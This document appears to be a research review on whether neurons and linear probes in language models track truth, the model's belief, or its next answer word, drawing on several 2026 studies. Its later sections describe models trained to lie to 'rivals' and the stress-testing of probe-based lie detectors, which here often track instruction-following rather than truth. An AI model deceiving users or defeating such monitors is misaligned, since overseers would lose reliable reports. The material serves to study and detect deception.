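| Sydney | incorrect? | usual | −1 | −1 | +1 | Yes | low | high |
| Canberra | correct? | swapped | +1 | +1 | −1 | No | high | low |
| Sydney | correct? | swapped | −1 | +1 | −1 | Yes | low | high |
| Canberra | incorrect? | swapped | +1 | −1 | −1 | Yes | high | high |
| Sydney | incorrect? | swapped | −1 | −1 | −1 | No | low | low |

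Affirmative questions under the usual mapping fill only the top two rows, where the two neurons behave identically. The neurons differ in the middle four rows. In the bottom two, the reversals cancel and the neurons behave identically again, but those rows are needed to rule out other kinds of neuron.

One such neuron follows the meaning of the answer, t × q. It is active whenever the question as worded deserves a yes, whichever word has to express it. To see which designs can detect it, take a neuron's average activation on true claims minus its average on false ones, and halve it. For a given polarity and mapping, this truth difference is

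$$D(q,k) = b_t + b_{tq}\,q + b_{tk}\,k + b_{tqk}\,qk$$

The coefficients measure how strongly the neuron tracks truth (b_t), the meaning of the answer (b_tq), truth combined with the mapping alone (b_tk), and the answer word (b_tqk). A neuron that responds only to the word "incorrect" has the same activation for true and false claims, so it adds nothing to D.

| Questions asked | What the data can estimate | What stays mixed |
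|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, usual mapping | b_t + b_tq + b_tk + b_tqk | everything |
| Both polarities, usual mapping | b_t + b_tk, and b_tq + b_tqk | the answer's meaning with the word |
| Affirmative, both mappings | b_t + b_tq, and b_tk + b_tqk | truth with the answer's meaning |
| Both polarities, both mappings | each coefficient | nothing |

If the model follows instructions, reversed questions are enough to keep a neuron that tracks the answer word from being mistaken for a truth neuron. Swapped mappings then show whether a neuron that changes with the question's wording tracks the answer's meaning or the word itself. With swapped mappings alone, a neuron that tracks the answer's meaning could be mistaken for a truth neuron.

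This analysis needs activations because, when a model follows its instructions, sign-aligned scores can't distinguish an answer-token neuron from a truth neuron whose signal later layers combine correctly with those instructions. Averaging t × a and y × a separates them, where t is the truth value, y is the answer and a is the activation. The truth neuron averages 1 for t × a and 0 for y × a, while the answer-token neuron averages 0 and 1.

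Other symbols can replace Yes and No. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) asks models to judge an answer with the letter A or B, and randomly chooses which letter means True for each question. Like shuffling the options, this averages out a preference for A, but it leaves a small chance correlation between letter and truth, typically about 0.05 with 400 questions. Asking every question under both mappings makes that correlation exactly zero. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found that the printed position of an option has its own effect, so each prompt should also appear with the options in both orders, which makes 16 prompts per fact.

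### Two truth directions

Most of the evidence on polarity concerns directions in activation space. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, set out to explain why classifiers that had learned truth from affirmative statements failed on negated ones. They gave models bare statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities, and negated each one by inserting "not". They then approximated each activation vector as

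$$\hat{a} = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where μ is the average for that topic and type of statement, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true whatever the polarity. The vector t_P is a polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. In layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. Along t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

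The product τp is the truth value a claim would have without its "not", and the polarity-sensitive direction tracks this product. For example, "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" is false and negated, so τp is +1, the same as for "Canberra is the capital of Australia". In the eight-cell table, t is the truth of the claim inside the question. If we read "Is it incorrect that Canberra is the capital?" as a question about a negated statement, t corresponds to τp and the general direction corresponds to t × q. A study has to specify in advance what counts as the claim, because otherwise the same neuron could count as a truth neuron under one description but not the other.

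The formula also predicts when a classifier trained on affirmative statements will fail. True and false affirmative statements differ by 2(t_G + t_P), and negated ones by 2(t_G − t_P). If the classifier uses the first difference as its direction, the separation it gets on negated statements is proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

The classifier transfers to negated statements when t_G is longer than t_P. When the two are equally long, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones, and when t_P is longer, it ranks the false ones above the true ones.

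All three cases occur in a single model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured the two directions across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10 per cent. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33 per cent, and by layer 16 t_G explained more than t_P. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions between layers 4 and 10, but in the middle layers it worked on negated statements too. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage of processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth.

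*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), an independent researcher's study, gives a sharper example in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. It put each fact into four forms (affirmative or negated, true or false) and tested the directions on facts it had not used to find them. The direction found from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negated ones, where it usually scored false statements above true ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on negated statements. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415. If they are about equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

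Vicidomini also looked for the most prominent direction in the differences between true and false statements, using both affirmative and negated statements without labeling which were negated. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. Mixing affirmative and negated statements is therefore not enough by itself, because an analysis that takes only the strongest signal can pick the one that reverses under negation.

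### Instructions and the last token

Bare statements help because they don't call for an answer word, but a truth direction found with them may not be the one a model uses when someone asks it a question. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with prompts that began "Is the following correct?" and ended "Answer:". For simple facts about cities, the truth directions from the two kinds of prompt were almost orthogonal in the early and middle layers. Directions from differently worded instructions were very similar to one another.

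Replacing the final colon with a period left the direction almost unchanged, so the last token itself mattered little. Dropping the word "Answer" brought the direction back close to the one for bare statements, even though the prompt still began by asking whether the statement was correct. The word "Answer" may lead the model to prepare its reply, so that its state at the last token holds both the coming answer and the truth of the statement. In most of these prompts, the correct answer for a true statement is Yes or True, so a probe could use either the answer or the truth.

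One of the study's prompts asks whether the model is able to evaluate the statement, so the literal answer is Yes whether the statement is true or false. The resulting direction still resembled the directions from the other prompts, which is hard to reconcile with a direction that tracks only the answer word. However, the model may have answered whether the statement was true instead, and the study did not analyse the models' answers.

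The last token matters more when it is the word that makes the statement true or false. Vicidomini ended every sentence with a period, so that "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." finish with the same token. Without the period, true and false sentences were already slightly separable before the first layer, with an average AUROC of 0.534 across six models. The AUROC gap between a single direction and a full probe also shrank from 0.094 to 0.016, which made the single direction appear to capture nearly all that the probe could find. Vicidomini attributes this appearance to the identity of the final word.

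### Separating judgement from its expression

*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), comes closest to testing the full design. It changes both the polarity of the question and the meaning of the response, but it tests directions rather than neurons.

The five main models were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. On GSM8K (maths problems), ARC-Challenge (science questions), MMLU and TriviaQA, each model answered a question and then judged whether its own answer was correct. On ANLI, it judged whether one statement followed from another, and on BeaverTails, whether a response was safe. The main averages cover 14 combinations of model and dataset. They leave out Gemma, which the researchers report separately, and two Qwen combinations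 with fewer than 100 wrong answers.

The researchers recorded the model's final-layer state just before it replied to "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No." Their readout, w, is the average state for correct answers minus the average for incorrect ones. They then applied the same w to states recorded under other instructions, testing only on questions they had not used to fit it.

To find the part of w that depends on the instruction, they subtracted the states for the same input under two different instructions. The pairs came from five response forms (Yes/No, True/False, A/B, B/A and a full sentence), together with affirmative and negated questions about entailment and safety. After centring these differences, they kept the directions that recurred most strongly across inputs, as many as two halves of the data agreed on. This gave an "expression subspace" with a median of eight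 dimensions. If the columns of E are those directions, the isolated judgement is

$$w_{\text{isolated}} = (I - EE^\top)\,w$$

The method finds E without using correctness labels, the negated correctness question, or the mappings in which No, False or 0 means correct.

The design doesn't need labels for which claims are true. Suppose a state contains a vector u multiplied by t, a vector v multiplied by t × q, and a vector s multiplied by q. Subtracting the state under the reversed question from the state under the affirmative one gives 2s + 2tv. Centring these differences removes the constant part, 2s, and leaves multiples of v whose sign depends on whether the claim is true. The direction they share is therefore v, the part that reverses with the question.

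One of the study's controls supports the account that the readout's trouble with the negated question comes from how truth combines with the instruction. Erasing linear information about which instruction the model had received (s) left the readout's median AUROC under the negated question at about 0.69, while removing the expression subspace raised it to 0.805.

| Instruction | Model's own answer | Readout from ordinary Yes/No | Isolated judgement | Readout fitted on this instruction |
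|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes means correct | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.815 |
| A means correct | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.808 | 0.804 |
| B means correct | 0.726 | 0.792 | 0.805 | 0.801 |
| 0 means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 |
| "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| False means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| No means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |

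Changing the symbols lowered the readout's average AUROC only slightly; swapping A and B reduced it by just 0.006. Most of the loss in AUROC came from making No or False stand for a positive judgement, or from negating the question.

The pattern also suggests that, besides truth, the readout had picked up a component that follows whether the coming word is affirmative or negative. "No means correct" changes the answer word but not its meaning, so a component that followed only the meaning would have caused no loss there, yet the readout lost about as much as under the negated question. A subspace estimated only from negated entailment and safety questions also restored the readout to 0.777 under "No means correct", which is consistent with this interpretation. The study has no prompt that combines a negated question with a swapped mapping. If the component does follow the word, the readout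 should recover on such a prompt, because the two reversals cancel.

The other tasks showed larger losses. Under negation, the readout fell to 0.504 for entailment and 0.480 for safety, while the isolated judgement reached 0.827 and 0.891. Jang and colleagues made predictions for Gemma-2-9B before running it. Its readout fell to 0.545 under the negated correctness question, while the isolated judgement reached 0.798. About half of the squared length of the ordinary readout direction lay inside the expression subspace, so much of the direction of a probe trained only on plain Yes/No questions can come from how the model has to respond.

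Researchers who have labels can vary the answer mapping in the training data, which is simpler than removing a subspace afterwards and worked nearly as well. A readout fitted on labelled examples from both A/B and B/A prompts reached 0.794 under the negated question and 0.789 when No meant correct.

The disruption appears late in the network. Halfway through the layers, a readout fitted at that depth had nearly the same AUROC under the ordinary question (0.786), the negated question (0.783) and "No means correct" (0.781). At three quarters of the depth, AUROC was 0.818 for the ordinary question but 0.756 for the other two. At nine tenths, it was 0.813 for the ordinary question, 0.632 for the negated question and 0.648 for "No means correct". When the prompt gave the response format before the question, the format could be decoded almost perfectly from the models' states before any reply,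 so the disruption was not simply due to the models registering the instruction late.

Poulis and colleagues found that negation inside a statement interferes with probes in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, while Jang and colleagues found that the required response interferes with probes in the later layers of the models they studied. The middle layers are therefore the most promising place to look for a signal of truth. The later-layer result also complicates another finding from Poulis and colleagues, that instructions to judge correctness helped probes trained on arithmetic to identify true statements about cities. They measured this at layer 25 of 32, which is late enough that the activations for both tasks might represent an upcoming affirmative answer as well as truth.

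Jang and colleagues also pushed activations along the readout direction three quarters of the way through the model. A push of one standard deviation raised the logit for the response meaning "correct", relative to the one meaning "incorrect", by 2.39 with Yes/No answers, 1.30 when A meant correct and 0.46 when B did. If the effects of judgement and letter add, the judgement accounts for 0.88 (half the sum of the two letter results) and a fixed shift towards A accounts for 0.42 (half their difference). Someone who tested only prompts where A meant correct would have attributed all 1.30 to the judgement.

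These question designs don't identify individual neurons that track truth. A direction can be unaffected by the answer word even if every neuron contributing to it responds to both truth and the word, because the neurons' responses to the word can cancel when summed. The judgement that these designs isolate may also reflect the model's estimate of what is true, which can be wrong.

### Models that ignore the reversal

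Models often don't say the required word, although the eight-cell predictions for an answer-token neuron assume that they do. When No meant correct, the models' own answers, interpreted according to the instruction, had an AUROC of 0.802 for Qwen2.5-14B, 0.665 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.579 for Mistral-7B and 0.479 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is slightly worse than chance.

An answer-token neuron can look like a truth neuron if the model ignores the instruction to swap Yes and No. Suppose the model says Yes to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and No to the same question about Sydney, under both the usual and the swapped mapping. A neuron that is high for Yes and low for No is then high for the true claim and low for the false one under both mappings. A researcher who labels answers by the required word instead of the word the model gave would wrongly conclude that the neuron tracks truth. If the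 model always follows the usual mapping but follows the swapped one on only a share r of questions, the apparent truth effect of a pure answer-token neuron, averaged over both mappings, is 1 − r. At r = 0.6, the effect is 0.4, compared with 1 for a pure truth neuron.

Two cases from Jang and colleagues show how this works with a readout. Both concern the negated question.

| Model and dataset | Model's own answer | Readout | Isolated judgement |
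|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 0.853 | 0.174 | 0.829 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 0.351 | 0.733 | 0.767 |

The 14-billion-parameter model handled the negation well and its readout almost reversed, while the smaller model tended to give the wrong word and its readout seemed to keep working. Across all 14 combinations, the readout fell further where the model gave the correct word more often (a rank correlation of 0.62 for the negated question and 0.60 when No meant correct). A readout that still works after the answer words are reversed is therefore weak evidence of tracking truth unless the model also gave the correct words.

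The remedy is to analyse neurons by the word that the model produced. With m for that word, a suitable regression is

$$a \approx b_0 + b_1 t + b_2\,tq + b_3\,m$$

with further terms for q and k if the neuron responds to the instructions themselves. If the model ignores the mapping completely, m equals t × q, and the data can't separate the word from the meaning of the answer, though they can still separate both from truth. If it ignores the polarity as well, m equals t and no analysis of those prompts will help.

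Keeping only the prompts where the model followed instructions does less harm in this design than with plain questions. Truth and the answer word stay uncorrelated as long as all eight cells still contain questions and are weighted equally. However, the remaining questions may be unusually easy, and some cells may lose many more questions than others.

It also helps to choose models and symbols for which reversal works. Dong and colleagues found that three Gemma models, phi-4 and Mistral-Small-24B said Yes to 19 to 36 per cent of questions about whether an action was wise, and to 75 to 90 per cent of questions about whether it was unwise or a mistake. Those rates are consistent with a model keeping the same stance and changing its answer word to fit the question, whereas the Qwen3.5 models tended to say No to both kinds of question. Post-training can matter too. In Laubrock's tests with negated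 statements, probes recovered truth almost perfectly from every model, but several base models did not use it in their answers until post-training corrected this.

Arbitrary labels are easier to swap than Yes and No. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) had models judge candidate answers with the labels X and Y, then with the labels exchanged. The two judgements agreed in 92.7 to 100 per cent of cases, counting only those where the model was confident under both mappings. Letters can also cause problems. When Dong and colleagues listed the letter for No first, the ranking of models by sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.58 with the ranking under the standard wording, compared with at least 0.87 for their same-polarity rewordings. A neuron specific to the word Yes may be inactive when the model answers X or Y, so only prompts that swap Yes and No can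 test it directly.

### What Yes means after a negative question

Putting "not" into the question is a poor way to reverse it. An English speaker who doesn't agree can answer "Do you not agree?" with either Yes or No and mean the same thing. In Japanese, answering a neutral negative question with "hai" (yes) confirms the negative. German and French have words, "doch" and "si", for contradicting the negative.

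In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight language models in six languages to questions about up to 105 moral stories. Some prompts asked for a sentence that began with yes or no. For each of those replies, the researchers used a fixed rule to classify the first word and another language model to judge what the whole sentence asserted.

The two readings disagreed in an average of 3.3 per cent of replies to plain questions and 31.3 per cent of replies to negative ones, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" The fixed rule treated yes as affirming the term in the question, so a reply of "Yes, it was fine" would count as a judgement that the act was wrong. When stronger judges re-examined a sample of the conflicting replies to negative questions, they sided with the reading based on the full sentence in 93 to 96 per cent of cases. They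 did so only about half the time for conflicts after plain questions, so some of the 3.3 per cent comes from the original judge's errors.

No single correction works for every negative question. In English, when a model opened with yes or no after "Don't you think ...?", the word followed the fixed rule 99 per cent of the time on average, compared with 22 per cent after questions like "Do you not agree ...?". For questions like "Wasn't it wrong?", the share was 97 per cent in English and 21 per cent for the Chinese counterparts. Models also differed on the same Japanese question. In the eight-cell design, the polarity q of a negative question can therefore be +1 or −1, depending on the wording, the language and the model. If a fixed rule miscodes 31 per cent of judgements at random, it shrinks a neuron's measured difference between affirming and denying replies to about 38 per cent of its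 true size.

Huang and colleagues recommend reading the sentence, or replacing yes and no with letters that stand for complete propositions. In a study of neurons, the model can begin with Yes or No and then finish the sentence. The activation just before the first word is paired with that word, m, and the sentence shows which claim the word affirmed. The question "Is it incorrect that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" should avoid most of the ambiguity, because a Yes affirms "incorrect". Huang and colleagues did not test that wording, but the two readings seldom disagreed on their plain questions, which named both terms of each pair, such as "right" and "wrong".

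## Does the signal follow the facts, the model's belief or its next word?

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It answers Yes to "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" and, if it follows instructions, No to "Is it incorrect that Sydney is the capital of Australia?". A neuron that tracks the model's belief has a high activation on both questions, and the activation stays high when the instructions swap Yes and No. The neuron passes every test in the t × q × k design, although the claim is false.

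"Belief" is a loose word for a language model. A workable definition, from von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, is the stance that the ordinary assistant takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. With that definition, the question about Sydney can have three outcomes:

| Model | Belief about the claim | Answer | Neuron that follows the facts | Neuron that follows belief | Answer-token neuron |
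|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the capital and says so | false | No | low | low | low |
| Is mistaken | true | Yes | low | high | high |
| Knows the capital but answers falsely | false | Yes | low | low | high |

We can test whether a neuron follows the facts or the model's belief by looking at statements the model is mistaken about. To test whether it follows belief or the answer word, we need answers the model doesn't believe. The first test is hard with an accurate model, because it makes few mistakes. If a model's beliefs are right 95 per cent of the time, a neuron that follows only belief shows 90 per cent of the truth effect of a neuron that follows only the facts.

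A neuron can track the facts when the model's judgement is wrong only if the network holds evidence that isn't reflected in that judgement. The best questions for this test are therefore ones the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

### Right answers that the model rejects

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* uses such questions. It gave four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters maths problems and questions about which actor played a character in a film, and sampled eight answers per question. When a question had both right and wrong answers, it took one of each and asked the model about each, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" It kept the pair only if the model favoured Yes or No by at least 70 to 30 for both answers.

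The models rejected some right answers and endorsed some wrong ones, which gave between 249 and 2,146 conflicts for each combination of model and subject. A signal of correctness should be higher for the rejected right answers than for the endorsed wrong ones, and a signal of the model's own judgement should show the reverse. The study recorded activations at the last token of the answer, before the request for a judgement, so the model was not yet about to say Yes or No.

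It computed three directions in one subject and tested them on the conflicts in the other. The usual truth direction is the average activation for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, regardless of the model's judgement. The correctness direction is the same difference computed separately for answers the model endorsed and answers it rejected, then averaged. The self-judgement direction is the average activation for endorsed answers minus the average for rejected ones, computed separately for right and wrong answers, then averaged.

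The table gives the AUROC for ranking wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected, averaged over the middle-to-late layers. A direction that followed the facts would score below 0.5.

| Model | Fitted on, tested on | Right minus wrong | Correctness direction | Self-judgement direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | maths, films | 0.722 | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | films, maths | 0.653 | 0.632 | 0.670 |
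| Llama-3.1-8B | maths, films | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.823 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | films, maths | 0.567 | 0.566 | 0.572 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | maths, films | 0.721 | 0.714 | 0.708 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | films, maths | 0.788 | 0.785 | 0.781 |
| OLMo-3-7B | maths, films | 0.874 | 0.833 | 0.928 |
| OLMo-3-7B | films, maths | 0.686 | 0.559 | 0.776 |

In every case, all three directions scored the wrong answers the model endorsed higher than the right answers it rejected. The confidence interval includes chance only for the correctness direction in the last row. Even within one subject, on held-out questions, the correctness direction ranked these right answers above these errors only for Llama-3.1-8B on maths, with an AUROC of 0.693.

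It may seem odd that a direction built to hold self-judgement constant should still follow it. The reason is that the two directions overlap. Let c be half the activation difference that goes with correctness and j half the difference that goes with self-judgement. Relative to a common centre, right but rejected answers lie at c − j and wrong but endorsed ones at −c + j. Along c, the gap between their average scores is

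$$2\bigl(\lVert c\rVert^2 - c\cdot j\bigr)$$

This is negative whenever c · j is larger than the squared length of c. For example, if j is three times as long as c and their cosine similarity is 0.5, the direction for correctness ranks the conflicts in the wrong order.

The score along the transferred correctness direction rose with correctness when the study compared answers to the same question and held self-judgement fixed, so the table does not show that the models lack information about correctness. The standardised coefficients were 0.098 to 0.226 for correctness and 0.347 to 0.685 for self-judgement. A classifier trained to cancel j might recover more of the correctness signal, but the study tested only differences between averages.

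The probability and length of the answers did not explain the results, and neither did the choice of subjects. The study applied the same directions, without refitting, to MMLU and TruthfulQA, inserting each candidate letter as the model's answer. In all 16 combinations of model, source and target, the self-judgement direction ranked endorsed answers higher (0.544 to 0.823) and the correctness direction ranked the conflicts in the wrong order.

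The self-judgement direction could still depend on the word Yes, since the judgements were Yes or No. As a control, the models judged the MMLU and TruthfulQA answers again, once with X for correct and Y for incorrect and once with the codes swapped, and the two were averaged. The self-judgement direction still did better than the correctness direction in all 16 combinations, by 0.176 to 0.682 in AUROC. Four of the confidence intervals included zero, all in two groups of MMLU answers where the models had rejected only 13 and 4 right answers. The control shows that directions derived from Yes/No judgements also predict judgements expressed in other symbols.

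Self-judgement is not quite the same as belief, though. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 75 per cent of its wrong answers in maths, while Llama-3.1-8B rejected 67 per cent of its right answers about films. The two models have very different thresholds for endorsing an answer (criteria, in signal detection terms), so some of what the study calls self-judgement may be a general readiness to endorse. The study lists familiarity, fluency and commitment to an answer as other possible ingredients. It also used an unusual set of questions, excluding any that a model always got right or always got wrong.

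These results change how to read earlier work on correctness probes. Researchers have often taken transfer between subjects as a sign that a probe has found truth, but here the part that transferred best was the model's view of its own answer. Surviving a change in answer word is similarly ambiguous. The judgement that Jang and colleagues isolated survived reversed instructions, but a signal of the model's view could do that too, since the models' ordinary Yes/No judgements separated right from wrong answers almost as well as the isolated judgement did. Li and colleagues kept only questions that their models answered correctly, so their truth neurons were never tested on cases where the facts and the model's view disagreed.

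The test is simpler for a single neuron than for a direction, because c and j are just numbers. The neuron's average on right answers the model rejects minus its average on wrong answers the model endorses is 2(c − j). A positive value means the neuron follows the facts more than the model's judgement.

### Perfect aliasing

A probe can also track the answer that a task requires instead of the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows this with a game. The system prompt gives the value of a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each prompt also assigns a random letter to each value, so the model's answer does not determine which letter it writes. The user's role corresponds to question polarity, and the letter assignment corresponds to the response mapping.

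With allies, the true bit always equals the required answer, so training a probe on those trials gives the same result whether the label is "true bit" or "required answer". Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the required answer add up to one. A probe that scores 0.01 for the true bit with rivals therefore scores 0.99 for the required answer.

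The main test used Gemma-2-9B, trained by reinforcement learning until it answered falsely on every rival trial. A probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit at the final layer, over three training runs. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not mean that the model had hidden or erased the truth.

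The ally-fitted probe did track the truth earlier in the network. In two of the Gemma runs, it was intact through layer 16 of 42 and fell to about 0.86 by layer 24. In the other run, it scored 0.354 at layer 26, 0.008 at layer 27 and 0.000 from layer 29 to the end. In a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on the same game, it reached 1.000 only at layers 10 to 13 of 32, fell to 0.000 at layers 18 to 21 and ended at 0.056. Jayabahu notes that Mallen and colleagues found a similar order in 2024. In their models, which were fine-tuned to answer falsely in some contexts, probes in middle layers usually matched the correct answer, while later ones sometimes matched the output. Jang and colleagues' readouts fit the same pattern, as they kept working under reversed instructions only up to the middle of the network.

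The approximation for neurons helps explain why the probe inverts. It gives the probe's score as roughly b₁T + b₂W, where T is the true bit and W is the answer the model is about to give, each coded ±1. With allies, T equals W, so the score is (b₁ + b₂)T and training favors any direction with a large b₁ + b₂. With rivals, W equals −T, so the score is (b₁ − b₂)T and the probe inverts in layers where b₂ is larger than b₁.

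Two other models partly support this account. They told allies the truth but gave every rival the same value, whatever the bit was. W is therefore constant with rivals and only the b₁T term varies, so the probe should work if b₁ is positive. It did, with final-layer AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. A probe that followed the required answer would have inverted here too. However, the models were trained separately, so b₁ and b₂ may differ between them. Their behaviour is also easy to misread, because always giving the same value looks like lying about half the time. Jayabahu recommends reporting the rate of false answers separately for each value of the truth.

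The remedy is to fit probes on contexts where the truth and the required answer disagree as well as contexts where they agree, and to randomise the output symbols. This requires labelled examples of false answers. The comparison somewhat favours the remedy, because the mixed probe had about twice as many training examples (700 against roughly 350).

A larger concern is that the prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe could be detecting a retained copy of the prompt. To test this, Jayabahu had an instructed version of Gemma work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe could detect a stated bit by layer 4, but when Gemma had to infer it, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. Copying doesn't easily explain that delay. But no model reliably deceived rivals in this version, so the test doesn't reproduce the main result.

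A related problem is that refitting a probe for each prompt can exaggerate the effect of wording. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Probes refitted on each version's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 with rivals, while a single probe fitted on one reference instruction and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one wording, both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, but with rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Selecting new neurons under every prompt can mislead in the same way, so it is safer to choose the neurons once and follow them across conditions.

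### Questions with a forced false answer

Von Klinski and colleagues put false answers into the training data more directly. They started from a probe trained on true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, both affirmative and negated. They then added yes/no questions about chemical symbols, with a system prompt that requires the wrong answer. For example, the model is told to always answer No, then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies, with Yes labelled honest and No labelled deceptive.

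In these pairs, only the false reply obeys the instruction, and the model gives it more than 99 per cent of the two replies' combined probability. A probe therefore can't do well on these pairs by tracking obedience or likelihood.

The researchers had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and tested probes on their short answers. They also built three small tests in which truth conflicts with something that often accompanies it. In the compliance test, the model has to put a sum in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is right but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The results are for Llama 3.3 70B.

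| Test | Statements only | With forced-opposite questions added |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers from the assistant, false ones from the character | 0.899 | 0.980 |
| Both answers placed in the character's mouth | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| True answer less likely than the false one | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True answer contradicts the character's private belief | 0.791 | 1.000 |
| True answer breaks a formatting rule | 0.105 | 1.000 |

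The statement probe almost completely inverted on the formatting test. Eight of the nine comparison probes also inverted, scoring between 0.032 and 0.393, and the ninth inverted on several other tests. Many of these "truth" probes were evidently tracking whether an answer followed instructions.

The researchers designed the training data to remove the confounds that the three small tests check for, so the perfect scores on those tests are less impressive than they look. The two tests with characters are more informative because the training data contained no role-play. The new probe was also trained on a third topic, so the table does not isolate the effect of the forced answers. A probe can also pass the small tests and fail elsewhere. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three but scored 0.171 when the character gave both answers.

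This study distinguishes the model's beliefs from what it says, but not from the facts. The researchers dropped every question on which the ordinary assistant disagreed with the facts, so a probe that tracked the assistant's beliefs, even mistaken ones, would have scored the same as one that tracked the facts.

Forced answers also help in a search for neurons. Unlike a natural error, a forced error is a wrong answer to a question the model can answer correctly, so the question's difficulty doesn't distort the comparison with correct answers.

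Each claim should appear under both instructions, "always answer Yes" and "always answer No", so that the model's next word is unrelated to whether the claim is true. If the prompt instead required No for every true claim and Yes for every false one, a neuron that merely responds to the word "No" in the instruction would separate true claims from false ones perfectly. When the instruction fixes the answer, the model may not assess the claim at all, because it doesn't need to. A neuron that stops separating true from false under these instructions could therefore still be a truth neuron, so failing this test is weaker evidence than passing it.

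### Choosing an answer before choosing its symbol

The layer profiles suggest that a model determines what is true before it selects which word to say. This order can also be seen across positions in the text. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied how Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B answer four-option questions. Their prompts list the options (A) to (D), one per line, and end with "Answer: (", so that the next token is a letter.

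They first trained linear probes on the activations at the line break after each option, to predict whether that option was the right one. Probes trained on school science questions also worked without retraining on questions about an object's colour, where they picked the right option every time across the middle and late layers of both models.

Wong and colleagues trained a second set of probes to identify the winner among all four options, both at the line break after the last option and at each token of "Answer: (". The winner became readable in intermediate layers at the line break, before the prompt had asked for an answer, but only in late layers at the "Answer: (" tokens.

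The winning text and its letter always matched in training, so those probes could have been detecting either one. To find out which, the researchers shuffled the letters, left the texts in place, and tested the probes without retraining them. At the line break, probes in the middle layers could still identify the position of the winning text but not its letter. Near the answer, the probes identified the new letter but could no longer identify the text's position. The model seems to choose the content first and tie it to a symbol later, a step the researchers call binding.

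The paper sometimes describes the target of its probes as the correct option and sometimes as the option the model will choose. These are nearly always the same on easy questions, so the early signal in the content stage could follow the model's choice instead of the facts.

Wong and colleagues also used activation patching to test which signals affect the answer. They ran the model on one prompt and replaced some of its activations with values from another prompt that differed in which letter or which text was correct. They then measured how far the patch restored the logit of the original answer, from 0 for no effect to 1 for full recovery.

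| Signal patched | Position | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether this option wins, moved to the option with the same letter | Line break after an option | 0.75 to 0.87 in Llama, 0.38 to 0.45 in Qwen |
| Whether this option wins, moved to the option with the same text | Line break after an option | About 0, or negative |
| Which option wins overall | Line break after the last option | Negligible |
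| Which option wins overall | The final "(" | Above 1 at its peak |

The first two rows make sense if the signal marks an option as the right one. Putting the mark on the line labelled B makes the model favour B, whatever text is on that line. Probes could read the overall winner at the end of the options, but patching it there had no effect. These patches changed only the few dimensions that the probes used, so the line break may hold a usable signal in other dimensions. The study covers two fairly small models and one prompt format.

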